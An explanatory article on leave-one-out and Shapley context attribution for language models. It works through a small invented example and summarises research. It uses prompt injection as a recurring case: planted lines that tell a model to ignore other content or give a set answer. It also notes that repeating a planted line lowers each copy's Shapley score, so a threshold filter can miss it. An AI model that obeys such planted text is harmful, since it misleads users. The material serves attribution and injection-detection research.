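# Leave-one-out and Shapley attribution: finding which text in a prompt influenced a language model's output

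## What does it mean for a piece of text to influence a model's output?

Leave-one-out and Shapley attribution are two methods for estimating how much each piece of a language model's input contributed to something the model wrote. In both, an analyst removes pieces of the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Leave-one-out removes one piece at a time. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a piece's effect over many combinations of the other pieces. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the wider task "context attribution" and defined it as finding the parts of the input, if any, that led a model to generate a particular statement.

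A piece of text can cause a model to write a statement without supporting that statement. Suppose a model misreads a sentence in a news article and writes something false. A search for support finds nothing, because no sentence in the article supports the false statement, but a causal method should find the misread sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores are forms of contributive attribution.

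### From context to probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate a response, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response R, with tokens r₁ to r_T, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where each factor takes into account the context C, the user's question Q and the response so far:

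p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(r_T | C, Q, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an overall probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore usually work with the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum (here about −10.5). The difference between two log-probabilities depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so a removal that cuts a response's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 gets the same score, about 1.39, as one that cuts it from 0.0004 to 0.0001. This is useful for long responses, where the raw differences would all be near zero. It is less obviously right for a one-word answer, because the first removal makes a likely answer unlikely, while the second affects an answer that was already very unlikely.

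An analyst can measure the effect of removing text from a prompt by scoring the original response again, without generating a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) samples a response once, then feeds the same tokens back into the model and records the log-probability it gives each of them. This fixed answer, statement or action is the target output. The analyst can score it even if the model would have written something else given the shortened context.

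The target output may also be one sentence of a longer response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then compute the probability of that sentence with the earlier part of the response left in place, which can hide some of the prompt's influence. Suppose a model first writes that the dinner is on Monday and then concludes that the meeting is on Tuesday. Removing the prompt text that gave the day of the dinner may barely affect the second sentence, because the model's first sentence still states it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) raises this objection against methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence at each step, and proposes tracing influence through the intermediate text as well.

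The context is all the text that a model receives before it produces the target output. In a plain chat, it consists of the developer's instructions and the earlier messages. With retrieval, a program also searches a document store or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) represents this step as a function that joins the query and the documents into one token sequence, which the model continues. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a search engine or an email program, and act on what they return. Each tool result is added to the context before the agent's next step.

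Documents and tool results often come from strangers, and they reach the model in the same token sequence as the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model will read, so that the model follows them. The example in *ContextCite* is a news article with a planted instruction that, if anyone asks about the election, the model should ignore everything else and report that a candidate has dropped out. Anyone who reads that line will recognise the attack, but few users read the whole article.

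### The value function and three choices

To score the context, an analyst first divides it into segments, which the method treats as units. A segment can be a sentence, a passage, a document or a tool result. Analysts usually keep some text in place throughout. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who mostly use sentences as segments, never remove the user's question.

The value function v(S) measures how strongly the model produces the target output when only the segments in the set S are present. It can be the log-probability of the target output, its probability, or 1 if the output appears and 0 if it does not. If N is the set of all segments, v(N) is the value with the full context and v(∅) is the value with every segment removed. Three segments have 8 subsets, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. A long document therefore has too many subsets for anyone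 to inspect v in full, so attribution methods summarize it with scores.

A model that learned the answer in training may give it even when the set of included segments is empty. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage stating that a function is available in version 1.x of the Python library pandas. The passage supports the answer, but a model that already knows the fact answers the same way without it, so the passage scores close to zero. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a good method should credit a segment for the knowledge it carries as well as for the effect of its text. Their objection is fair if the goal is to check the evidence behind an answer, but a score near zero is correct if the goal is to find which text changed the model's behaviour. Such a score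 is easy to misread as meaning that the passage is irrelevant.

Researchers used removal to explain machine-learning models long before language models became common. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods all rely on removal and differ in just three choices.

1. **How to remove a feature.** Most of the models they studied need every input filled in, so methods substitute zeros, default values or averages over plausible values. Covert and colleagues require that the result no longer depend on what was there before. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test, because large shapes survive the blur. Language models accept text of varying length, so an analyst can simply delete a segment or put a placeholder in its spot.
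2. **What behaviour to measure.** A method can track the model's own prediction, or how far that prediction lies from the correct answer. When the task is to explain a wrong answer, the first is the one to use: a segment that pushed the model towards its mistake should get a high score for the mistake.
3. **How to summarise the effects.** One option is the drop when a single feature leaves the full set, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is the leave-one-out score. Another is the gain when a single feature joins the empty set, v({i}) − v(∅). The Shapley value averages over all the sets in between.

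The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of them, 68 of which were new. *ContextCite* fits the same scheme. It deletes sentences, measures the rescaled probability of the response, and summarises the results of random deletions by fitting a linear model, whose weights become the scores.

The first two choices determine v, and the third uses only v. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores computed from the same v therefore summarise the same model behaviour. If they disagree about a segment, it is because they summarise v differently, so measuring the model more accurately would not resolve the disagreement.

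Covert and colleagues trace the logic of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one circumstance. They note that removal shows what makes the model behave as it does, but not what causes events in the world or who is to blame for them.

Other techniques also link outputs to text, but they measure different things. Gradient scores measure how the output would respond to an infinitesimal change in a token's internal representation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that such local approximations can underestimate the effect of deleting the token. Attention scores add up the attention weights that the model's layers give each token. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, they nearly matched *ContextCite* on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. A model asked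 to cite its sources may cite text that did not influence its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a model that learned Germany's capital in training can answer "Berlin" without using the documents, then cite any document that mentions Berlin, even one about its nightlife. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that its decision to cite depends heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. Training-data attribution estimates how the model would behave if its developers had trained it without certain examples.

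### The Tuesday example

A small invented case makes it possible to compute every score by hand. A user asks an assistant when the meeting is, and the context contains three segments:

- **A**, a line planted by an attacker, tells the model to say that the meeting is on Tuesday.
- **B** says that the meeting is the day after the board dinner.
- **C** says that the board dinner is on Monday.

The target output is the model's answer, "The meeting is on Tuesday". In the idealised case, the model follows A whenever A is present, and otherwise deduces the answer from B and C if both are present. So v(S) = 1 if S contains A or both B and C, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

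| Segments present (S) | v(S) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing points to a day |
| A | 1 | the planted line suffices |
| B | 0 | the day of the dinner is missing |
| C | 0 | nothing links the meeting to the dinner |
| A, B | 1 | the planted line suffices |
| A, C | 1 | the planted line suffices |
| B, C | 1 | Monday plus one day |
| A, B, C | 1 | both routes lead to Tuesday |

The example combines two patterns that are common in real systems. *MaxShapley* (2025), which assigns credit to sources in AI-written search answers, notes that retrieved sources contain both complementary and overlapping information. Here B and C complement each other, and A overlaps with the pair. A, the attacker's line, also pushes towards the answer that the honest evidence supports, so it is harder to say what A did than it would be if A had produced a false answer.

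A real model's results would be less tidy. It might sometimes ignore the planted line or make an arithmetic mistake. With no evidence, it might guess a weekday. If it favoured none of them, one guess in five would be Tuesday, so v(∅) would be somewhat above zero.

### Necessary and sufficient

A segment i is necessary for the target output if the model doesn't produce that output without it, and sufficient if the model produces the output from that segment alone. In the idealised example, necessity means that v(N) = 1 and v(N∖{i}) = 0, and sufficiency means that v({i}) = 1.

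By these tests, A is sufficient but not necessary, because the model still answers Tuesday from B and C when A is removed. Neither B nor C is necessary or sufficient alone, but together they are sufficient. To stop the model from answering Tuesday, one has to remove A and at least one of B and C. These results depend on the starting context, so if the attacker had never planted A, B and C would each have been necessary.

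*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) treats sufficiency and necessity as matters of degree. A factor's sufficiency is the probability of the output when the factor is present, and its necessity is the probability that the factor is present when the output occurs. Both depend on which cases one counts and how one weights them. If the eight rows of the table count equally, A has a sufficiency of 1, because all four rows with A give Tuesday. Its necessity is 0.8, because A is present in four of the five rows that give Tuesday. B and C each have a sufficiency of 0.75 and a necessity of 0.6.

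Segment A can have a necessity of 0.8 even though removing it from the full context changes nothing. Removing it tests one change in one situation, whereas the 0.8 measures how often A is present when the model gives the answer, across all eight situations. Watson and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of cases, the value function behind the Shapley value is a measure of sufficiency. A segment's marginal contribution, the change in v when it joins a set of others, is then how much more sufficient it makes that set.

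Necessity and sufficiency also differ in measurements on real models. Trinh and colleagues took the segment that each of several attribution methods ranked first. They measured how much of the accuracy gain from the full context the segment recovered on its own, and how much of that gain was lost when they deleted the segment from the full context. On Llama 3 8B, the top segment chosen by TokenShapley, a Shapley-style method, recovered 46% of the gain on its own, but deleting it removed only 6%. Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the remaining segments can supply the same information, as B and C do when A is gone. The top segment chosen by TracLLM, a method for tracing outputs back through long contexts, recovered 50%, and deleting it removed 75%, so some of its contribution depended on other segments being present.

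## What does removing one segment at a time show?

Trinh and colleagues deleted only the segment that each method had ranked first. Leave-one-out attribution deletes every segment in turn, always starting again from the full context. The leave-one-out (LOO) score of segment i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

where N is the set of all segments. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take v to be the log-probability of the model's original response. They consider the resulting score perhaps the simplest measure of importance and the easiest to interpret.

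The score measures how much less likely the model would have been to produce this output if one segment had been missing and all the other text had stayed the same. It doesn't measure the effect of removing two segments together. It also doesn't show what the model would have written instead, because the analyst scores the same target output each time.

For n segments, LOO needs n + 1 evaluations of v, one with the full context and one for each deletion. Twenty segments take 21 evaluations, compared with about a million to cover every subset. Of the summary techniques that Covert and colleagues reviewed, only removing features one at a time and including them one at a time need so few evaluations. Even so, Liu and colleagues note that LOO on a long context can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response, so researchers have developed faster approximations.

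By 2014, image researchers were covering parts of a picture to see how a classifier's prediction changed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the same idea to language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. In small four-layer networks, they set single dimensions of the word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words in a network) to zero. They also erased whole words from film-review sentences and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label in three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. In the most accurate of the three, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" had the highest average scores on this measure. The study measured the effect on the correct label, whereas context attribution usually measures the effect on what the model wrote.

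Some words in their study had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a lukewarm review that called a film flat but praised one performance. The correct label was negative, and erasing "revelatory" made that label more likely. A negative LOO score for a prompt segment also means that the target output becomes more likely when the segment is removed. Suppose the Tuesday context also contained an old email that put the meeting on Wednesday, and that this email lowered the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.6. Its LOO score would be 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. If the target output is false, a segment with a negative score may well contain the correct answer.

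### Redundant and complementary segments

In the idealised Tuesday example, the planted line A is enough for the answer, and so are B and C together. The LOO scores are:

| Segment removed | What remains | v of what remains | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | A and C | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | A and B | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

All three scores are 0, even though v rises from 0 with no segments to 1 with all three, so the answer came entirely from the text. Each score is correct, because the model would still have answered "Tuesday" after any single deletion. But the zeros don't mean that all three segments can be deleted together, because the model would then no longer answer "Tuesday".

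Removing one segment at a time can go wrong even with only two segments, as the table below shows. The total effect is v with both segments minus v with neither, and v(∅) is 0 in every row.

| How the segments work | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | LOO scores | Sum of LOO scores | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
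| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When either segment suffices, removing just one doesn't change the output, so LOO gives both a score of zero. When the effect requires both segments, removing either one eliminates it, so LOO counts the whole effect twice. If the effect required five segments together, LOO would count it five times. The scores add up to the total effect when the segments contribute separately, as in the last row. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example from a real model, where a response about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two sentences and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

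*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the redundant case with a question about the release date of the second season of *Andor*. The context contains an injected instruction to output April 22, 2025, and a legitimate sentence giving the same date. Removing either one leaves the other, so the probability of the answer may hardly fall and leave-one-out may miss the injection.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that long documents often repeat facts. In one polling report, a chart and the text on the same page both give a figure of 92%, and another chart and sentence give it again 27 pages later. Yuan and colleagues checked 154 questions from a benchmark of long documents. For 19.5% of them, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere other than the place the benchmark lists as evidence. A language model did this labelling, and human reviewers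 who rechecked part of it found that it had missed some copies, so the true share may be closer to 30%.

They then covered the listed evidence with grey boxes and asked the questions again, leaving at least one copy of the fact elsewhere in the input. Across four models, 76–94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20–53% did. So for 41–56% of the correct answers, covering one place made that place look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact stated there. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because the input repeated the fact. They show how much a single removal can miss when there is redundancy, while the 19.5% is a better guide to how often such redundancy occurs.

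Redundancy has the same effect when the units are agents instead of passages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which three roles had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0, but LOO gave them 0, 8 and 0. The paper also describes an extreme version in which every agent has an identical clone, so removing any one agent leaves its clone to do the same work.

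### Scoring each segment on its own

The opposite test adds one segment, i, to an empty context. The resulting value, v({i}), is the single-text score. In the Tuesday example, this score is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so it identifies the planted line that LOO missed.

Scoring each text by itself misses texts that work only together. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two texts, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text supports the conclusion alone, so both may get low single-text scores. Leave-one-out would give both high scores, as long as nothing else in the context led to the same conclusion.

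Single-text scores also need a baseline. If the model guesses "Tuesday" a fifth of the time with no segments in the prompt, even an irrelevant segment scores about 0.2. Covert and colleagues subtract this baseline, v(∅), which brings the irrelevant segment's score near zero and leaves the ranking unchanged.

With two segments, the LOO scores add up to more than the total effect by v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), and the baseline-corrected single-text scores add up to less than it by the same amount. This quantity is the interaction between the segments. It is 1 when the output requires both segments and −1 when either is enough. In the second case, the LOO scores add up to less than the total effect and the single-text scores add up to twice the total effect.

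Running both tests therefore tells an analyst more than either one alone. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) makes a similar case for classifiers, arguing that a single "importance" score is ambiguous and that each word should get one score for necessity and another for sufficiency. If the model does not produce the target output without any segments, the possible results are:

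| | High single-text score | Single-text score near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **High LOO score** | The segment is enough by itself, and the rest of the context is not enough without it | The output needs the segment, but the segment works only with other text |
| **LOO score near 0** | The segment is enough by itself, but so is the rest of the context | The segment is irrelevant, or it belongs to a combination that other text can replace |

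A falls in the bottom left cell. B and C fall in the bottom right, and their scores are the same as those of irrelevant text, such as a sentence about the office car park.

The measurements behind the scores provide a little more information. Removing A left the answer in place, so the remaining text must be enough to produce it. Neither B nor C is enough alone, so the model must be combining them. In a context of a hundred segments, the same reasoning would show that at least two of the other 99 work together, but not which ones. To find them, the analyst can delete A permanently and compute LOO again on the remaining text. B and C now score 1 each, because A is no longer there to produce the answer without them.

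Li and colleagues scored single words and also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision. In the Tuesday example, that set has two members, A and either B or C.

None of these tests can establish which text the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two places state the same fact, covering one, the other or both cannot show which one the model used. In the Tuesday example, the model may have followed the planted line without ever working out the date from the dinner, and A's LOO score would still be 0.

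### When leave-one-out is the right tool

Researchers often treat LOO as a quick but inaccurate substitute for the Shapley value. *MaxShapley* evaluates LOO partly by how closely its ranking of sources matches the ranking by full Shapley values, and finds that LOO does worse than the paper's own method. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide what to keep in a context, concludes that LOO is reasonable when compute is limited but not the best choice when accuracy matters more.

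For some decisions, though, LOO is more useful than a Shapley value. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delete one document from a prompt and will leave everything else alone. LOO compares the context with and without that document, which is the only comparison relevant to the decision. A Shapley value also averages in the document's effect when other documents are missing, but the developer isn't considering removing those.

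Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare attribution methods partly by how far the log-probability of the response falls when they remove the k highest-scoring segments. For k = 1, they call leave-one-out (LOO) an oracle, because no method can find a single deletion that causes a larger drop. Liaw and colleagues aim to estimate the LOO values, and prove bounds on the error of their estimates.

The guarantee covers only a single deletion. In the Tuesday example, removing two segments stops the answer only if one of them is A, but all three segments score 0, so the scores don't show this. Pruning many segments at once runs into the same problem, so LOO's weaker performance in *Shapley Context Pruning* is unsurprising. Deleting one segment at a time and recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids the problem but requires many more evaluations.

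A correct LOO score can also mislead when someone uses it for a decision unrelated to deletion. Yuan and colleagues discuss EVICT, a method that covers the part of a document that a model cites, asks the question again and withholds the answer if it has not changed, on the grounds that an unchanged answer did not depend on the evidence. They estimated that if Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the place listed in the benchmark, this rule would withhold 86% of the correct answers whose fact had a copy elsewhere in the input, compared with 16% in a comparison group chosen to have no copy. The covered region was unnecessary in those cases, but the answer could still have come from the document.

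Even as a measure of deletion's effect, a score applies only to the context in which the analyst measured it. Suppose the board moves its dinner to Wednesday and someone updates segment C. The genuine evidence now points to Thursday, but the planted line, A, still makes the model answer "Tuesday". A's LOO score for that answer is now 1, though its wording is unchanged. A developer who kept the line because it scored 0 before the update would have an assistant that gives the wrong day.

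## How does the Shapley value divide credit among segments?

Leave-one-out measures what a segment adds to a context that already contains everything else. The Shapley value also counts what the segment adds when some or all of the other segments are missing. In the Tuesday example, every leave-one-out score is 0, but the Shapley value gives most of the credit to the planted line.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed the method in 1953 to divide the money that a group of players earns by cooperating among its members. A function v gives the amount that each possible subset of the players could earn. For a prompt, the segments are the players and v is the value function.

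Text doesn't meet two of Shapley's original conditions. He assumed that a group with no members earns nothing, but a language model also responds to an empty prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) therefore divides only the difference between the full prompt's value and the empty prompt's. Subtracting the same baseline from every v(S) leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. Shapley also assumed that two separate groups earn at least as much together as they do apart. The Tuesday example violates this condition, since A earns 1 alone, B and C earn 1 together, and all three earn 1 rather than at least 2. Later game theorists dropped the condition (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*).

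### Averaging over every order

Suppose the segments arrive in an empty context one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in v at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three segments can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
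| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

In a given ordering, A gets the credit unless B and C both come before it. If they do, the credit goes to the later of the two, because it completes the evidence.

Many orders lead to the same comparison. In both A, B, C and A, C, B, for instance, A joins an empty context. Grouping such orders gives the usual formula, where n is the number of segments and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out segment i:

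φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n! orders, and in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the members of S arrive before i. Dividing this count by n! gives the weight of S. For A, the possible sets are ∅, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A adds 1 to each of the first three and nothing to the last, so its Shapley value is again 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3.

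The weights for each set size add up to 1/n. Only one set has size 0 and only one has size n − 1, so the baseline-corrected single-text score and the leave-one-out score each have a weight of 1/n. With two segments, the Shapley value is the average of these two scores. With a hundred segments, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1%. Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets, so analysts estimate it from a sample of subsets when the context is long.

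### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties, which game theorists call axioms. For text they are:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of the context.
- **Symmetry.** Two segments get the same score if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect.
- **Null player.** A segment that never changes v, whatever else is present, gets 0.
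- **Additivity.** If v is the sum of two value functions, each segment's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

To see why the axioms allow only one set of scores, consider a value function that is 1 if every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Segments outside T never change its value, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they split the total equally and get 1/|T| each. The first three axioms therefore determine the scores for any such function and any multiple of one.

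Every value function is a sum of multiples of these simple functions, plus a constant baseline. The Tuesday function equals "A is present", plus "B and C are present", minus "A, B and C are all present". The subtraction is needed because the first two terms add up to 2 when all three segments are present. By additivity, A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Any rule that gives a different answer breaks at least one of the axioms.

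Leave-one-out violates only one of the Shapley axioms, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues prove that leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom, and it satisfies additivity because each score is the difference between two values of v. The axioms therefore favor the Shapley value only if the scores need to add up. They need to if a search company wants to divide a fixed sum among the sources behind an answer, but there seems to be little reason for them to if a developer is looking for the sentence that broke a prompt. The Shapley value's axiomatic guarantee also assumes that v gives the same number each time for a given subset, which fails when an analyst samples new outputs for every subset.

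### From games to model inputs

Statisticians used the Shapley value long before language models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, which divided the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the Shapley value to single predictions.

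The Shapley value became a standard tool with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treated an explanation as a small model that starts from a baseline and adds a score for each input that is present. They pointed out that six existing methods already had this form, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for altered versions of an input.

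Lundberg and Lee then looked for scores with three properties. Local accuracy means the scores and the baseline add up to the prediction. Missingness means an absent input gets 0. Consistency means that if an input contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not be lower in the first model. They concluded that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

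Lundberg and Lee's proof has a gap. They claimed that symmetry follows from their three other properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Suppose the output requires three inputs together, and an analyst always adds them in the same order. The third input gets all the credit and the first two get none. This rule has the three properties but is not the Shapley value, so symmetry has to be a separate assumption.

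Symmetry is a real assumption for text, because prompts have an order. Scoring segments only in the order the model reads them would also be legitimate, but it would favour whatever came last in a chain of evidence. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed a compromise that drops symmetry and averages only over the orders that fit what the analyst knows about causes, such as those in which a cause comes before its effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows or believes beforehand.

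Lundberg and Lee also had to define what it means for an input to be absent in SHAP, because a model that predicts loan defaults, for example, can't run without an income figure. They defined v(S) as the model's expected prediction given the values of the inputs in S. If S contains only the applicant's income, v(S) is the average prediction for people with that income. Much of the criticism of Shapley explanations is about this average, which an analyst doesn't need when deleting segments from a prompt.

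### Copies of a sentence

Suppose a context contains k copies of a sentence, any one of which is enough to produce the output, and no other text affects it. In any order, only the first copy added changes v. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each gets a score of 1/k. The Shapley value does better here than leave-one-out, which gives every copy 0 when k is at least 2, but its scores still shrink as k grows.

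This shrinking can change a ranking. Suppose a planted sentence raises the probability of a false answer by 0.3, a page from a manual raises it by 0.2, and the two effects add. With one copy, the planted sentence ranks first. If the attacker plants it twice and the second copy leaves the probability unchanged, each copy scores 0.15 and the manual page ranks first.

In the Tuesday example, repeating the planted line, A, also reduces the credit that B and C receive. B gets credit only when C comes first and B second, which happens in one out of every (k + 1)(k + 2) orders when there are k copies of A. The same holds for C with the roles reversed.

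| Copies of A | Score of each copy | All copies together | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

As an attacker repeats a line, the copies' combined share of the credit rises while each copy's score falls. A filter that flags segments scoring above 0.3 would catch the line when it appears once or twice but miss it when it appears five times. Adding up the scores of matching sentences would avoid this problem, but it would give the attacker nearly all the credit for an answer that the legitimate evidence still supports.

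Copying a segment can also lower its combined share. If the planted line is absent, B and C work only together and get 1/2 each. If the context then includes B twice, C gets 2/3 and each copy of B gets 1/6, so B's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues derive the general rule for two inputs, one of which has an exact duplicate. Without the duplicate, an input's score is half its effect alone plus half its effect when added after the other input. With the duplicate, the two copies' combined score is two thirds of the effect alone plus one third of the effect after the other input. Duplication therefore raises the combined share of text that works by itself and lowers that of text that works only in combination.

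Kumar and colleagues worked with SHAP's averages and with numerical features that always take the same value as each other. Their result uses only one fact about v, that one copy has the same effect as two, so it also applies to repeated text wherever that is true. They regard the result as a defect because two descriptions of effectively the same model get different explanations. A context with two copies is arguably different, since someone would have to remove both to eliminate their effect. But an analyst who wants to know how much a claim contributed, rather than a single occurrence of it, has to group the copies first.

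### Do additivity and averaging answer a useful question?

Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms, singling out additivity, which Osborne and Rubinstein call "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the null-player axiom) in their game theory textbook. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom would also allow a much cruder rule that gives 0 to segments that never matter and splits the credit equally among the rest. In the Tuesday example, that rule gives A, B and C a third each. Only additivity excludes it, and Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning.

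Naudot and colleagues, who apply Shapley values to prompts, set the additivity axiom aside for a similar reason, since they never combine games. With log-probabilities, though, combining games is routine, because the values for a response's sentences add up to the value for the whole response. Additivity ensures that a segment's score for the whole response equals the sum of its scores for the separate sentences. The crude rule lacks this property, and so do Shapley values based on plain probabilities, which multiply across sentences.

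Consistency, the requirement that a segment's score not fall when its effects grow, gives a reason to accept the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 theorem by Young that combines consistency with efficiency and symmetry. The crude rule of equal shares fails this test as well. Suppose B alone had been enough for the answer and C had been irrelevant. A and B would then get half each. In the actual example, A adds at least as much to every set of other segments as it would in that case, and it adds more to {B}. Yet the crude rule lowers A's score from 1/2 to 1/3, while its Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

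The objection to averaging is harder to answer. Each marginal contribution measures something specific, such as what A adds when only B is there. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average is a sensible summary, because people who ask for an explanation usually have one contrast in mind. They use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow long, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton thought that the temperature is the better explanation, because long wings require it but can result from either mutation.

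The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, which agrees with Lipton's ranking. The right temperature is necessary, since the wings stay short without it. But A, B and C get the same scores in the Tuesday example, even though the model still answers "Tuesday" without the top-scoring segment, the planted line. The scores therefore don't show whether the top-scoring factor is necessary. This objection applies fully to text because it concerns only the averaging, not how v was measured.

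The Shapley value is the expected effect of adding a segment to a random set of the others, where all set sizes are equally likely and all sets of the same size are equally likely. This average could interest someone who maintains a document store and doesn't know which documents a search will return together. But real searches don't return random sets, so someone with logs of which documents appear together could average over those combinations instead.

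Another of Kumar and colleagues' examples doesn't apply to prompt segments. They consider a model that multiplies independent numbers whose averages are all zero. The Shapley value gives each number an equal share of the result, even if one is far larger than the rest, which they find uninformative. Segments are either present or absent, so equal shares hide no such difference between them. If an answer requires all five segments of a prompt, equal shares are reasonable.

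### One model, many Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem applies only once someone has chosen v, and Sundararajan and Najmi show how much the attributions can vary with that choice. Eleven of the removal methods that Covert and colleagues list use the Shapley value, but they define v in different ways.

Some choices of v give credit to inputs that the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares its input y and ignores a second input x. In the data, x and y are usually 1 or 2, but rarely both are 5. The model then outputs 25, about 22.5 above its average. Because y is always 5 when x is 5, knowing x alone is enough to raise SHAP's expected prediction to 25, so SHAP splits the increase equally and gives x and y about 11.25 each.

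The researchers found the same effect in a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven got non-zero scores when they took expectations over the training data. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical, because no two patients then shared a value and any one input identified the patient.

The null-player axiom still holds in these cases, but it applies to v and not to the model. Learning x changes v even though the model ignores x. To fix this, Sundararajan and Najmi give each input a fixed replacement value when it is absent. They prove that, for given replacement values, only the resulting scores satisfy a set of axioms about the model itself. These include linearity, symmetry, a zero score for unused inputs, and two conditions about changing an input's units and increasing its value.

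Deleting segments from a prompt is a removal of this second kind, with nothing as the replacement. A segment that has no effect on the model's output in any combination gets exactly 0, so the examples with phantom credit don't carry over to text. A segment can still have more than one Shapley value, depending on how segments are removed and what v measures. Replacing a segment with a placeholder can have a different effect from deleting it. Naudot and colleagues generate a new response for each subset and measure its similarity to the original, which is a different v from the probability of the original response.

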